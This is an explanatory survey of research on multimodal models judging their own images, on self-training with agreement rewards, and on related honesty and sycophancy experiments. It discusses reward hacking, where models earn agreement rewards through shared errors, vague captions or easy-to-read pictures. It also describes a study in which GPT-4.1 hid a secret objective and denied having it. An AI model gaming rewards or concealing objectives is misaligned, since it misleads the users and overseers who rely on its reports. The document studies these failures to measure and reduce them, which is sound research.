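A model that checks its own work may also be biased toward approving it. In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried two prompts on BAGEL. In one, they asked it to verify whether a picture matched the request. In the other, they told it that the picture contained mistakes and asked it to find them.

With the first prompt, BAGEL often approved pictures with obvious errors. In the published example, a hand holding scissors casts a faulty shadow on a sunlit wall. BAGEL replied that the image "effectively fulfills the user's original intent". With the second prompt, it criticised the shadow's position and shape. Huang and colleagues conclude that looking for errors activates understanding BAGEL already has.

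That conclusion needs a test on correct pictures, and the pilot doesn't report one. A model that is told a picture has faults might name one even if the picture has none. BAGEL's criticism, that the shadow was inconsistent with the light source, could apply to almost any shadow. The pilot also gives no rate for either prompt.

Other evidence suggests that models could often report faults that don't exist. GPT-5 agreed with several of Gary Smith's made-up complaints about his labelled drawing. In the Draw-or-Decline experiment, a reminder that some edits might be impossible also led BAGEL to refuse many possible ones, even though the reminder was milder than telling BAGEL outright that something was wrong.

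A proper test would give both prompts to the same model for, say, 500 correct pictures and 500 faulty ones. If the second prompt led the model to find 90% of the real faults but also to report faults in 85% of the correct pictures, it would have barely improved the model's ability to tell the two groups apart. The reported faults would also need checking, since a model can reject a faulty picture for the wrong reason.

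The most thorough measurements of self-checking come from medicine. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged in a fresh session whether its own answer was right, given the image and the question. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers.

That rate is probably too high for pictures of people at a table, because the researchers found that false approvals were 22 to 34 percentage points less common on general images than on medical ones. The medical images were also existing ones rather than pictures the models had drawn.

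Repeating the check did little good. When the models used the verdicts in five rounds of self-correction, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but approved at the end. The models corrected at most 5.9%.

### Judges that favour their own work

A model may approve its own errors because it can't detect them or because it is biased toward its own style. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) studied the second possibility with captions. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all the captions, once with human captions for reference and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

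A model may score its own captions highly because they are good, not because it is biased. The researchers therefore adjusted the scores, first for how generous each judge was and then for how well each writer's captions scored with all the judges. The adjusted scores showed how much extra credit a judge gave to a particular writer.

All 12 models gave their own captions extra credit, with or without the reference captions. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. Most of the other judges marked this caption down, but Gemini gave it a perfect score. Models built on the same Qwen language models also tended to favour each other. Koyama and colleagues express the bias in standard deviations, so their results are better evidence of how consistent it is than of how many points it adds.

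No published study seems to have run the same test on generated images, and the nearest evidence is mixed. *EduIllustrate* (2026) compared Gemini and GPT-5 as judges of illustrated explanations. GPT-5 scored its own work at 81.8%, about 21 points higher than Gemini scored it, and ranked itself first, while Gemini ranked it last. Gemini scored its own work at 88.8%, compared with 79.6% from GPT-5. Without human scores, it is hard to know how much of each gap came from a model overrating its own work and how much from the other model underrating it.

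*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compared models' ratings of written answers with human scores. GPT-4o overrated the answers of GPT-5, a model from its own family, more than any other model's, while Gemini 3 overrated every model's answers. *The Single-File Test* (2026) also found that Gemini rated generated web pages leniently, but its 17 comparisons were too few to show whether Gemini favoured its own pages.

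The caption test would be easy to adapt. Several unified models would draw from the same prompts, each would judge all the pictures without knowing which model drew them, and people would count the real faults. In the earlier experiment, where models swapped pictures, they were not consistently better at reading their own, but that experiment tested how accurately they answered questions, not how leniently they graded.

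### Errors that the maker and the checker share

The share of all claims that are wrong and unflagged is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors the checker misses. Suppose a system makes 1,000 specific claims about its pictures and 100 are wrong. A checker that misses 10% of the errors leaves 10 wrong claims unflagged, or 1% of all claims, while a self-check that misses 60% leaves 60, or 6%.

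A self-check is likely to have the higher miss rate because a model tends to make errors on the same pictures when it checks them as when it makes them. A model that merges two overlapping people into one when it reads an image may also fail to notice that it drew them merged. The same weakness lets a model earn a high CCTA by getting a fact wrong twice.

Jin and colleagues measured the effect by having each of six models judge the wrong answers of all six. After adjusting for how readily each judge approved answers and how convincing each wrong answer was, they found that the odds of a model approving a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. For example, a model that approved half of the other models' errors would approve between 70% and 89% of its own.

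Repeating the same check has limited benefit. Suppose a model never notices half of the errors and misses each of the others 20% of the time. One check misses 50% + 10% = 60% of the errors, two miss 52%, and three miss 50.4%. However many times the check runs, at least half of the errors, or 5% of all the claims, remain unflagged. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) mathematically derives a limit of this kind, and recommends changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence instead of repeating the check.

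A related problem arises when a system generates several pictures and keeps the one its checker scores highest. *Flash-BoN* (2026) gives an example with the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples". When the same model both chose the picture and graded the result, it could give a high score to a picture that fit its own bias but not the prompt. A higher score from the same checker is therefore weak evidence that the pictures improved.

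### Making a check more independent

One remedy is to hide the user's request from the model that reads the image, because a model told that the user asked for five people may report five even if the image shows a different number. The model can instead be asked only "How many people are there?", and ordinary code can compare its answer with the claim.

Hiding the expected answer from a model keeps that answer from influencing it, but doesn't make the model better at reading the image. When Jin and colleagues had models answer the medical questions again without seeing their first answers, the models made the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time.

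The researchers had more success with a narrower question. If the first answer is "five people" and a fresh attempt gives "four", the system turns the disagreement into a specific question, such as "How many heads are visible behind the table?" Another fresh session answers it without seeing either number, and the system uses that answer to decide whether to keep the first one. In a trial, this extra step withdrew false approvals at about twice the rate of correct ones (23.9% versus 12.1%), but it left about three-quarters of the false approvals in place.

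Atomic questions also help with generated pictures. Huang and colleagues compared two pictures for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it", only one of which was correct. A judge asked for an overall grade gave both pictures 0.848. When the researchers instead asked "Does the tree partially hide the bench?", the probability of "yes" was 0.914 for the correct picture and 0.592 for the wrong one. The correct picture now scored higher, but a system that accepted anything above 0.5 would have approved both.

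A system can guard against a judge that says "yes" too readily by asking about the alternatives too. In one of their setups, Li and colleagues asked whether a picture showed exactly three of something, exactly four and so on, and accepted the result only if exactly one answer was "yes". This catches a judge that contradicts itself by saying "yes" to both "exactly four people?" and "exactly five people?"

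Specialised tools make different errors from a language model. Software that reads lettering would catch the emergency box that BAGEL labelled "EIME" instead of "FIRE", but it would miss a correctly spelled "Nigeria" in the wrong part of Africa. An object detector can count people without access to the original request. Li and colleagues found that detectors work best on regular-looking objects, when someone has tuned them or supplied labelled examples. They do poorly on malformed pictures that a person would refuse to count.

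*FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) checks a video by having a language model list the atomic claims that the video should satisfy and send each one to a suitable tool, such as an object detector or a sound detector. It then uses simple rules of logic to check whether each claim holds always, at some point, or until something else happens. For example, if a guard has to tap a badge before a door opens, FVScore can detect that the door opened slightly too early. Judges of the whole video tended to overlook such errors.

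On videos with several linked events, FVScore's correlation with human ratings of how well the video matched its prompt was 0.58, compared with 0.41 for the best rival. For the timing of sound and picture, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.24. On a set of simpler prompts, FVScore was only slightly ahead (0.73 against 0.70). Do and colleagues wrote the harder prompts themselves and used rated examples to teach the system which violations people care about.

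In a version without the rated examples, examining four times as many frames lowered the correlation for fit with the prompt from 0.55 to 0.28, because the tools' detectors lost track of objects in blurred frames and reported violations that hadn't happened.

The simplest remedy is to use a different model as the checker, but different models often fail on the same questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared which questions 17 vision-language models got right and wrong. The average correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. By one estimate, the 17 models together were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Some of this correlation arises because hard questions are hard for all the models, but that still makes a second model less useful if the hard pictures are the ones that need checking.

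Combining several judges can reduce a model's bias toward its own captions. Koyama and colleagues combined five of the models in their study and found that the group was much less biased toward its members' captions. For GPT-4o's captions, the bias fell from 1.08 to 0.23. The group agreed with human judgments about as well as GPT-4o alone did on one dataset and slightly less well on another, but every check requires running five models.

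### Why self-checks may still be worth running

A weak check can still be better than none. The self-check in the example above misses 60% of the errors, but it reduces the share of claims that are wrong and unflagged from 10% to 6%. Whether that justifies the false alarms depends on how much harm they do. Redrawing a good picture wastes time, while rewording a true sentence as "I asked for five people" does almost no harm.

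Self-checks are also easy to set up because the model is already running. *MODUS* (2026) describes a unified model that can locate named objects in an image. Its developers have it generate several pictures and keep the one with the highest confidence score for locating the requested objects. This needs no extra training or second model, but the published examples don't show how often the choice was right.

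Training can improve self-checking. After reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues' version of BAGEL scored 83.9% on an image benchmark when it revised its own pictures, 5.8 points above the original BAGEL. The training itself accounts for part of that gain. During training, any revision that didn't improve on the first picture got the lowest reward in its group, which should discourage the model from fixing faults that don't exist.

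The model that made a picture often knows more than an outside checker about what the user wanted. If someone writes "the same as before, but with my sister in a red hat", a checker that sees only the final picture and its caption cannot know how many people "before" included. Seeing the conversation helps the model compare the picture with the request, but it is harmful while the model is counting what the picture shows. The system can therefore have a fresh session describe the picture without the request, save that description, and only then compare it with what the user asked for.

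A self-check also runs before the user sees the reply. An independent checker can too, if the company runs it in time, but a review after release can only count the errors. The reply shouldn't present a weak check as a strong one. "I've checked the picture and all five people are in it" may be an honest report of a check that misses most errors, and a user who believes it is less likely to count the people.

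## Training experiments that reward agreement between text and image

A self-check can stop a bad picture from reaching the user, but it probably won't improve the next one. Several research groups have therefore trained models using the models' own judgments. The model draws pictures from a prompt, and its reading side (the part that interprets images) scores how well each one matches the prompt. The score then serves as a reward or decides which pictures become training examples. This method avoids the cost of having people label pictures, but it can also reward errors that the reading side misses.

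### One prompt, four pictures and an update

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, give the clearest formula for such a reward. In their method, GvU, the reading side receives the finished picture *I*, and the software looks up the probability it assigns to each token of the original prompt, t₁ to t_L. The reward is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

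R = [p(t₁ | I) · p(t₂ | I, t₁) · … · p(t_L | I, t₁, …, t_L₋₁)]^(1/L)

Taking the *L*-th root keeps long prompts from scoring low merely because they are long.

Suppose the prompt is "five people" and each word is one token. For a picture of five people, the reading side might give "five" a probability of 0.4 and "people" 0.9, so the reward is √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6. For a clear picture of four people, "five" might get only 0.1 while "people" stays at 0.9, and the reward drops to 0.3.

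The model draws a group of pictures from the same prompt, and the software compares each reward with the others in the group:

Advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With four invented pictures, the average reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.15:

| Picture | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | 0.6 | +1 |
| Four people | 0.3 | −1 |
| Four people | 0.3 | −1 |
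| Four people, but the reading side counts five | 0.6 | +1 |

The update changes the model's weights to make pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty term penalizes drifting too far from the original model. This procedure is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In the example, it reinforces the miscounted picture exactly as much as the correct one.

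Pan and colleagues trained the unified model X-Omni this way on 50,000 text prompts. Its score on GenEval, a benchmark that uses object-detection software to check the number, colour and position of objects, rose from 0.68 to 0.81, and its score on the counting part rose from 0.60 to 0.74. Because the detectors are separate from X-Omni, this gain doesn't depend on the model's ratings of its own images.

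### Selecting pictures with a yes-or-no question

A simpler approach is to have a model check its own pictures against their prompts and train it on the ones it accepts. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, first had each model draw pictures from prompts and answer whether each picture fitted its prompt. The share of "no" answers, which they call the *non-unification score*, reached 58% for VILA-U.

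When a model rejected a picture it had generated, a larger outside model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, agreed with the rejection more than half the time on most tasks. Han, Chen and colleagues conclude that weak image generation causes most of the disagreement between a model's generation and its understanding, and that the understanding is good enough to supervise the generation. But they examined only rejected pictures, so their calculation leaves out the faulty pictures that the model approved, which are the ones that would corrupt training.

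For training, they took about 6,000 prompts from the benchmark T2I-CompBench++ and had each model draw ten pictures per prompt. They kept the picture with the highest probability of a "yes" and dropped any prompt for which the reading side approved none of the ten pictures. They then trained the model to draw the chosen pictures from their prompts.

| Model | Drawing score (benchmark's own measures) | Own pictures rejected (%) |
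|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro, before | 35.2 | 26.2 |
| Janus-Pro, after | 43.3 | 17.0 |
| Show-o, before | 49.7 | 1.0 |
| Show-o, after | 52.7 | 0.1 |

Janus-Pro improved by about eight points, and returning halfway through training to the prompts set aside earlier raised its score slightly further, to 44.2. A variant that trained it on pairs of chosen and rejected pictures produced almost no gain, with a score of 35.4, so the result depends on how a developer uses the verdicts as well as on the verdicts themselves.

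Even before training, Show-o rejected almost none of its own pictures, including many that were wrong. On GenEval's prompts about position, only 28% of its pictures were correct, but Show-o rejected just 2% when it checked them. If both figures describe the same pictures, at least 70% of them were wrong and Show-o still approved them. A developer who measured only self-agreement would have seen little to fix.

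The training was meant to improve image generation, but it also changed how the models judged images. To find out whether the new judgments were better, Han, Chen and colleagues took images on which the old and new versions of a model disagreed, and checked which version Qwen agreed with. For Janus-Pro, Qwen agreed with the new version 58% of the time on average. Most of the improvement came from detecting faults that the old version had missed.

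They attribute this to the weights that reading and drawing share. Training that makes a wrong picture less likely for a prompt can also make the model less likely to match that prompt to the picture. Their evidence for this mechanism is indirect because they measured the similarity of prompts and pictures as a proxy for the quantity in their theory.

Spatial relations were an exception. When the old and new versions of Janus-Pro gave different verdicts, Qwen's verdict matched the new version's only 27% of the time. Yet the share of its own spatial pictures that Janus-Pro rejected fell from 31% to 22%. Some of that drop was justified, because its spatial drawing improved, but agreement rose on the same prompts where the changed verdicts were mostly for the worse. The 27% is a rough figure, since there may have been few disagreements.

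### A model that writes, draws and judges

UniCorn goes further by having the model write the prompts too. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) built it on BAGEL, which plays three roles:

1. As *proposer*, BAGEL writes 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including counting, spatial layout and lettering.
2. As *solver*, it draws eight pictures for each prompt.
3. As *judge*, it explains what is right and wrong with each picture and then gives it a score from 0 to 10. The researchers drop a prompt if its best picture scores below 7.

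Simple rules then turn the results into four kinds of training example. BAGEL learns to draw the best picture from its prompt (5,000 examples), to write the prompt when shown the picture (5,000), to reproduce the judge's assessment (3,000), and to turn a low-scoring picture into a high-scoring one (1,000). Training took about seven hours on eight GPUs.

BAGEL's drawing improved on all six outside benchmarks. On T2I-CompBench, its overall score rose from 82.2 to 88.5 and its score for numbers of objects from 70.4 to 83.5. Its ability to read images stayed about the same. Leaving out everything except the drawing examples had a very different effect:

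| Test | Original BAGEL | All four kinds of example | Drawing examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing from short prompts (TIIF) | 71.0 | 74.7 | 72.3 |
| Perception (MME) | 1,685 | 1,660 | 311 |
| Questions about images (MMBench) | 84.6 | 84.1 | 24.3 |
| College-level questions (MMMU) | 52.8 | 53.8 | 23.0 |
| Fine visual details (MMVP) | 69.3 | 70.0 | 7.1 |

After training on drawing examples alone, BAGEL drew slightly better than before but could barely interpret images. Its MMBench score was about what guessing among four options would give. Such a model would be useless for a self-check, but a developer who tested only its pictures would have recorded an improvement. Han, Fang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of any training from images back to text. The results fit that explanation, because removing any one of the other kinds of example did far less damage.

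To test whether drawing and reading fit together, they created *UniCycle*, which goes from text to image and back to text. The model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about its own picture, such as how many people it shows. An outside language model compares the answers with the prompt and a set of reference answers. UniCycle has 1,401 prompts and 2,968 questions. If a prompt has *n* questions and the answer to question *k* gets a score *s*ₖ between 0 and 1, then

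Soft score = (1/n) Σ sₖ

Hard score = 1 if every sₖ = 1, and 0 otherwise

A model that answers two of three questions correctly gets a soft score of 0.67 and a hard score of 0. The average hard score rose from 36.6% for BAGEL to 46.5% after UniCorn's training. It is unclear which model was the judge, because the main text names Qwen3-235B but an appendix describes using the same unified model.

Like the Self-Generative-Understanding test described earlier, UniCycle scores answers against the original content, here the prompt, not the picture the model drew. A higher score can therefore mean that the model draws better, that it reads pictures better, or that it mistakenly sees what the prompt asked for in its own pictures.

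### Captioning a picture and drawing it again

The loop can also run from image to text and back to an image. In Unified-GRPO, which Yan, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders*, the model writes a caption for a picture *x* and then generates a new picture *x̂* from that caption. The reward is the similarity between the two pictures according to CLIP, the pair of networks behind CLIPScore:

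R = cos(CLIP(x), CLIP(x̂))

The model writes several captions for each picture, and GRPO makes the ones that led to a close copy of the picture more likely. A caption that mentions a dog's yellow hat should get a higher reward than one that leaves it out, because mentioning the hat makes it possible for the copy to include it.

Yan and colleagues used about 1,000 images to train two unified models, UniWorld and Janus-Pro:

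| Test | UniWorld before | UniWorld after | Janus-Pro before | Janus-Pro after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of original and redrawn picture | 79.0 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 89.1 |
| Drawing (GenEval) | 84.0 | 89.0 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Questions about images (MMBench) | 83.5 | 84.8 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| College-level questions (MMMU) | 58.6 | 58.2 | 41.0 | 41.6 |

The similarity score in the first row averages scores from four vision networks, including CLIP, which also supplied the reward. UniWorld's scores from the two networks outside the CLIP family rose by about ten points each, so the improvement in the redrawn pictures wasn't limited to CLIP's score.

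UniWorld's overall accuracy on a broad test of image understanding barely changed (56.3% to 56.5%), but its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 68.8% on reading text and from 70.0% to 58.4% on understanding documents. The reward may have partly caused these drops, because a similarity score gives little reward for copying each letter correctly.

The same tests show large gains on fine details, with accuracy on small objects rising from 5% to 45%, but there are reasons for caution. Guessing would have scored about 27%, so failing to see the objects doesn't fully explain the original model's 5%. It may have been answering in the wrong format, for example. The scores also suggest that the small-object test had only about 20 questions.

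The captions grew longer during training, although the prompt contained no instruction to lengthen them. Four commercial language models compared them with captions from GPT-4o and disagreed widely. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's captions 89% of the time, while o4-mini preferred them 21% of the time. These percentages don't measure whether the added details were true, and a longer caption contains more statements that could be false.

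In the UniWorld version, the reward might not depend on the caption's words. The image generator receives an internal vector from the end of the caption instead of the text, and this vector can carry information about the original picture that the words omit or get wrong. In principle, a caption could call a yellow hat green while the vector preserved the yellow, and the copy would still look right. Passing only the written words to the generator would prevent this.

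Training also went wrong when the researchers let it change the visual encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model. In their example, the redrawn picture lost two pumpkins and a candle. They kept the encoder fixed in all their main experiments.

### Charts that a program can verify

All the methods so far rely on a neural network to decide which picture is right. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, used computer programs instead. They worked with charts, which a program can draw exactly. Starting from a version of BAGEL that already had some training on charts, they repeated the following steps for four rounds:

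1. The model draws charts from 336 test requests.
2. Its reading side answers questions about each chart, such as whether the title is correct, to find out what the model draws badly.
3. Fixed rules use the results to plan about 36,000 new charts, with more of the kinds that went wrong.
4. The model writes plotting programs for these charts. Software runs each program and checks that the chart has the requested data, text and colours.
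5. The model trains on the verified charts, and its reading side trains on questions about them.

The model's reading side is therefore used only to choose what the model practises drawing. If it approves a misdrawn bar, the model may get too few examples of that kind of bar, but it is never trained to reproduce the misdrawn chart.

To score the results, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 476 simple charts with 14,440 questions. On the easier of its two levels, the model's score rose from 45.7% to 60.2%. The model reached only 46.3% when it was trained further on the original data for the same number of steps.

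A control experiment tested the simpler method, in which the model's own reading side selects the pictures. For each of 15,320 requests, the model drew two charts, and the researchers trained it on the one its reading side rated higher. This raised the score by 0.5 points, while training on verified charts made from the same requests raised it by 8.6. The comparison slightly disadvantages self-selection, because UniCorn picked from eight pictures and Han, Chen and colleagues from ten. But when a model draws most charts badly, the better of two will usually still contain errors, and drawing more can help only if at least one is good.

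The scorer was a frozen copy of the original reading side. If the researchers had used the newest version in each round, scores could have risen because the reader became more lenient, even if the charts had not improved. They also used an outside model, Qwen3.6-35B, as a scorer, and its scores rose from 37.4% to 57.9%.

Much of the gain came from more accurate text in the images. Over both levels, text accuracy rose from 56.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy in matching values, colours and order to the right items rose from 13.6% to 27.3%. A sales chart from the trained model would probably have a correct title but many wrong bars. On a harder chart benchmark, the model improved only from 11.0% to 11.9%. Its general image understanding fell by about three points on two standard tests.

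### Measuring the reader's own mistakes

This study usefully measures how often the reading side is wrong. A chart that a program has drawn correctly meets every requirement, so any "no" from the reader is a false alarm. The researchers use the rate of false alarms to correct their estimates. In an invented example, if the reader approves the colours in 60% of the model's own charts but rejects the colours in 10% of correct charts, they would put the model's real success rate at 70%.

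If a chart matches the request, a reader could answer every question correctly by repeating the request, without looking at the chart. Wang and colleagues therefore had the program redraw each chart with one change, such as two swapped colours. If the request specifies a red line and the edited chart shows a blue one, a reader that repeats the request will answer "red". The researchers scored the questions whose answers the edit had changed.

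They also tested the reader on charts the model had drawn. People answered 392 questions about 196 of these charts without knowing the reader's answers or which version of the model had drawn each chart.

| Test of the reader | Before training (%) | After three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed details it reported correctly in edited charts | 55.6 | 87.2 |
| Errors it missed in the model's own charts | 34.1 | 34.1 |
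| Correct details it rejected in the model's own charts | 10.6 | 3.8 |

The training taught the reader to notice changes in cleanly drawn charts but didn't help it find real errors in the model's own charts. Its sensitivity stayed at about 66%, while its false alarm rate fell. The test on edited charts alone would have made the self-check look much better than it was. A checker that detects artificial faults therefore still needs testing on the faults the model actually makes.

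The reader was better at ranking the model's weaknesses than at judging single charts. Its ranking of which kinds of requirement failed most often correlated with human rankings at 0.82 to 0.91. The reader is therefore good enough to help plan the next round of training, but not to decide whether a particular chart is safe to send.

### How a model can earn the reward without becoming more accurate

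A model can earn a reward for agreement by making the same error in its text and its image, as with the miscounted picture at the start of this section. Training may even spread an error between the model's image generation and its image understanding. UniCorn trains BAGEL to write the original prompt when shown the picture judged best. If the prompt asked for five people and the judge missed that the picture shows four, this example teaches the model to describe four people as five. The claims BAGEL makes alongside such pictures would then become less accurate, while its UniCycle score could rise. Han, Fang and colleagues don't report how many of their examples contain such errors. The chart researchers avoid the problem by labelling each question with what the chart shows, even where that differs from the request.

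One of UniCorn's comparisons fits this worry. The researchers trained a second version of BAGEL on examples built with a much larger outside model. It drew about as well as the self-trained version, scoring 74.4 against 73.8 on TIIF and 44.9 against 42.6 on another benchmark, OneIG. But its hard score on UniCycle was 40.0%, compared with 46.5% for the self-trained version. Han, Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that a model coordinates its abilities better when it learns from itself, but shared errors could produce the same pattern. To distinguish between these explanations, people could answer the UniCycle questions from the pictures and count how often the model's answer matched the prompt but not the picture.

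A model can also raise its agreement score by making the text vague, but only if it controls the text. GvU and Internal Gap use fixed prompts, so the model can't make them vaguer. UniCorn's proposer could drift towards easy prompts such as "a cat on a sofa", and UniCorn also favours things the model can already draw, because it drops prompts that have no high-scoring picture. Its ten categories and their detailed rules work against this. In Unified-GRPO, the captions became more detailed because the copy depended on them. If a developer instead rewarded agreement between a finished picture and the sentence below it, the model's safest choice would be a vague sentence such as "Here is your picture".

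The model can also make its pictures easier to read. GvU's reward rises whenever a picture makes the words of the prompt more predictable. In principle, a banner reading "five people" above four diners could raise it. Less extremely, the model could come to draw every picture as a few well-separated objects on a plain background. UniCorn's score for the variety of its pictures on OneIG did fall, from 0.251 to 0.203. Pictures can be less varied without being worse, since GPT-4o scored 0.151 on variety and had the best overall score in the same comparison.

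Using answers from outside the model makes these shortcuts harder. *UniGame* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes its correct answers from an existing set of questions about photographs, so the model it trains, Janus-Pro, gets no reward for agreeing with itself. The model's drawing side creates difficult tests for its reading side. A small added network alters the model's internal version of a photograph, and the drawing side turns the result into a new image. The added network learns to produce images that make the reading side answer wrongly, while the reading side learns to answer correctly anyway.

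UniGame's weak point is that the altered image may no longer fit the old answer. Su and colleagues use CLIP to discard images that have changed too much, but CLIP could easily miss that one of five people has disappeared. Their method raised Janus-Pro's "consistency score" from 63.7 to 68.3, compared with 64.7 for ordinary training. The score combines a test of redrawn pictures with a test of world knowledge in pictures, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model's statements match its images.

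### What the experiments measured

The six studies differ in how far their results depend on the model's own judgment:

| Method | Results scored by the model or an earlier version of it | Results scored from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Gap | How often the model rejects its own pictures | Drawing, by the benchmarks' measures; changed verdicts, by Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| UniCorn | UniCycle, according to the appendix | Drawing, by benchmark software and Qwen2.5-VL-72B; UniCycle, by Qwen3-235B according to the main text |
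| Unified-GRPO | None of the main results | Redrawn pictures, by four vision networks; captions, by four commercial language models |
| Recursive Self-Improvement | Charts, by the frozen original reader | Charts, by Qwen3.6-35B and text-recognition software; the reader's verdicts, by people |
| GvU | The reward during training | Drawing, by object detectors and GPT-4.1 |
| UniGame | None of the main results | Drawing and reading, by standard benchmarks |

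Nearly all of these scores measure either whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for or whether the model correctly answers questions about supplied images. Better drawing should reduce mismatches between text and image even in a system that never checks its pictures. If the system always writes "Here are five people" when a user asks for five, that sentence will be true more often as the drawing improves, but the system will be no more likely to flag a picture that came out wrong.

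None of the six papers reports a test of accompanying claims, in which the model replies to a user and someone compares the reply with the picture. VisTA came closer by training a model to state in its reply that an edit was impossible. Among the six, the closest is the human check of the chart reader, which compared the model's judgments of its own charts with what people saw in them. But the researchers asked the model about one requirement at a time, whereas a chatbot replying to a user isn't told which details to mention or whether to mention a fault.

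## Evidence on whether such training makes models more truthful

No published study appears to have rewarded a model for agreement between its text and images and then tested whether it became more truthful on subjects unrelated to images. The evidence is therefore indirect and has to come from related experiments, most of them on text alone.

### Tests that come close

Su and colleagues measured UniGame's effect on a model's understanding with four benchmarks that use questions about images. In *Ask, Solve, Generate*, Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) trained three unified models on unlabelled images and likewise reported results only for image understanding and drawing.

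Part of the reward depends only on agreement. The model answers several wordings of the same question about an image and is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. BAGEL's score on college-level questions about images still rose by 3.5 points, presumably because its most common answer is usually right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the right one 60% of the time, independently for each of five wordings. Its majority answer will be right 68% of the time. If it picks the right one only 40% of the time, its majority answer will be right 32% of the time, and rewarding agreement will mostly train it to give the wrong answer more often.

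In the closest thing to a direct test, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (*Sight Beyond Text*, 2023) trained language models on instructions and answers about images, then tested them on text alone. One of the tests was TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 trained this way did better on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA than Meta's own chat version, which had been trained on more than a million human annotations. So training on images can affect truthfulness in text. But these models couldn't generate images and weren't rewarded for making text and images agree, and Tu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the quality of the written instructions.

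### Teaching a model to admit its errors

A model that has practised admitting small errors may also admit more serious things. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested this on GPT-4.1 with a method they call self-report fine-tuning:

1. They collected 385 school-level questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer.
2. They trained the model on two short conversations per question. In one it answers correctly and in the other incorrectly. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.
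3. They gave the trained model long tasks with a secret objective and told it to keep the secret. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more.
4. They asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

The training conversations contained no secrets, but the model confessed almost every time. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits (recall) with the share of its admissions that are true (precision):

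F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original model always denied having a secret, so its F1 score was 0. Training raised the score to 0.98, and the trained model almost never confessed to an objective it didn't have. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the secret's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training. It still pursued its secret objectives about as successfully as before, so training had made it more honest under questioning without improving its behavior.

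The most informative control separates what is true from what the model believes. Li and colleagues picked very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, and trained two versions of the model on opposite replies:

| | Trained to match the facts | Trained to match the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| After the wrong answer, which the model believes | "No, that was false." | "Yes, that was true." |
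| After the right answer, which the model doesn't believe | "Yes, that was true." | "No, that was false." |
| Did it go on to admit hidden objectives? | Mostly not | Largely, though less than after the original training |

Learning to say false but sincere things improved the model's honesty elsewhere much more than learning to say true things about its answers, which helped only a little. The improvement apparently came from practice in reporting beliefs, which matters for any plan to train models with an outside checker's verdicts.

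Another control suggests that the model has to make the errors itself. When Li and colleagues put the wrong answers into the conversation and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its secrets, and on two of the tasks it was much less likely to admit having one. The full method therefore requires teaching a model to make mistakes on purpose.

Some of the confessions may also reflect a weaker tendency to obey the developer. The order to keep the secret came from the developer, and when developer and user instructions conflicted, the trained model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation but recommend tests in which honesty doesn't require breaking a rule.

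Image generation could supply errors to train on without anyone having to teach the model to make them. Suppose a model draws four people, writes "Here are five people", and is then asked "Is that sentence right?" If the model can see that there are four, training it to say "No" gives it practice in honestly admitting an error. If it miscounts and sees five, training it on an outside checker's "No" would teach it to contradict its own belief. That training might still make it more accurate about crowded pictures, but Li and colleagues' control suggests it would do little for its honesty elsewhere.

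### Holding an answer under pressure

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. A model may answer a question correctly but change its answer when the user favours another one, and training can target this inconsistency. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train against it.

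In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers a plain question. The researchers then add a line in which the user prefers a wrong answer, and train the model to give its original reply anyway. In activation consistency training (ACT), they make the model's internal state similar in the two cases. If *h* is the list of numbers inside the network at a given layer and word, training reduces

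L = average of ‖h(question with the user's opinion) − h(plain question)‖²

over all layers and the words that the two prompts share at the end. They trained on questions from three datasets and tested on a fourth, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. The table gives the share of cases in which each model avoided the user's wrong answer:

| Model | Before training (%) | After BCT (%) | After ACT (%) |
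|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
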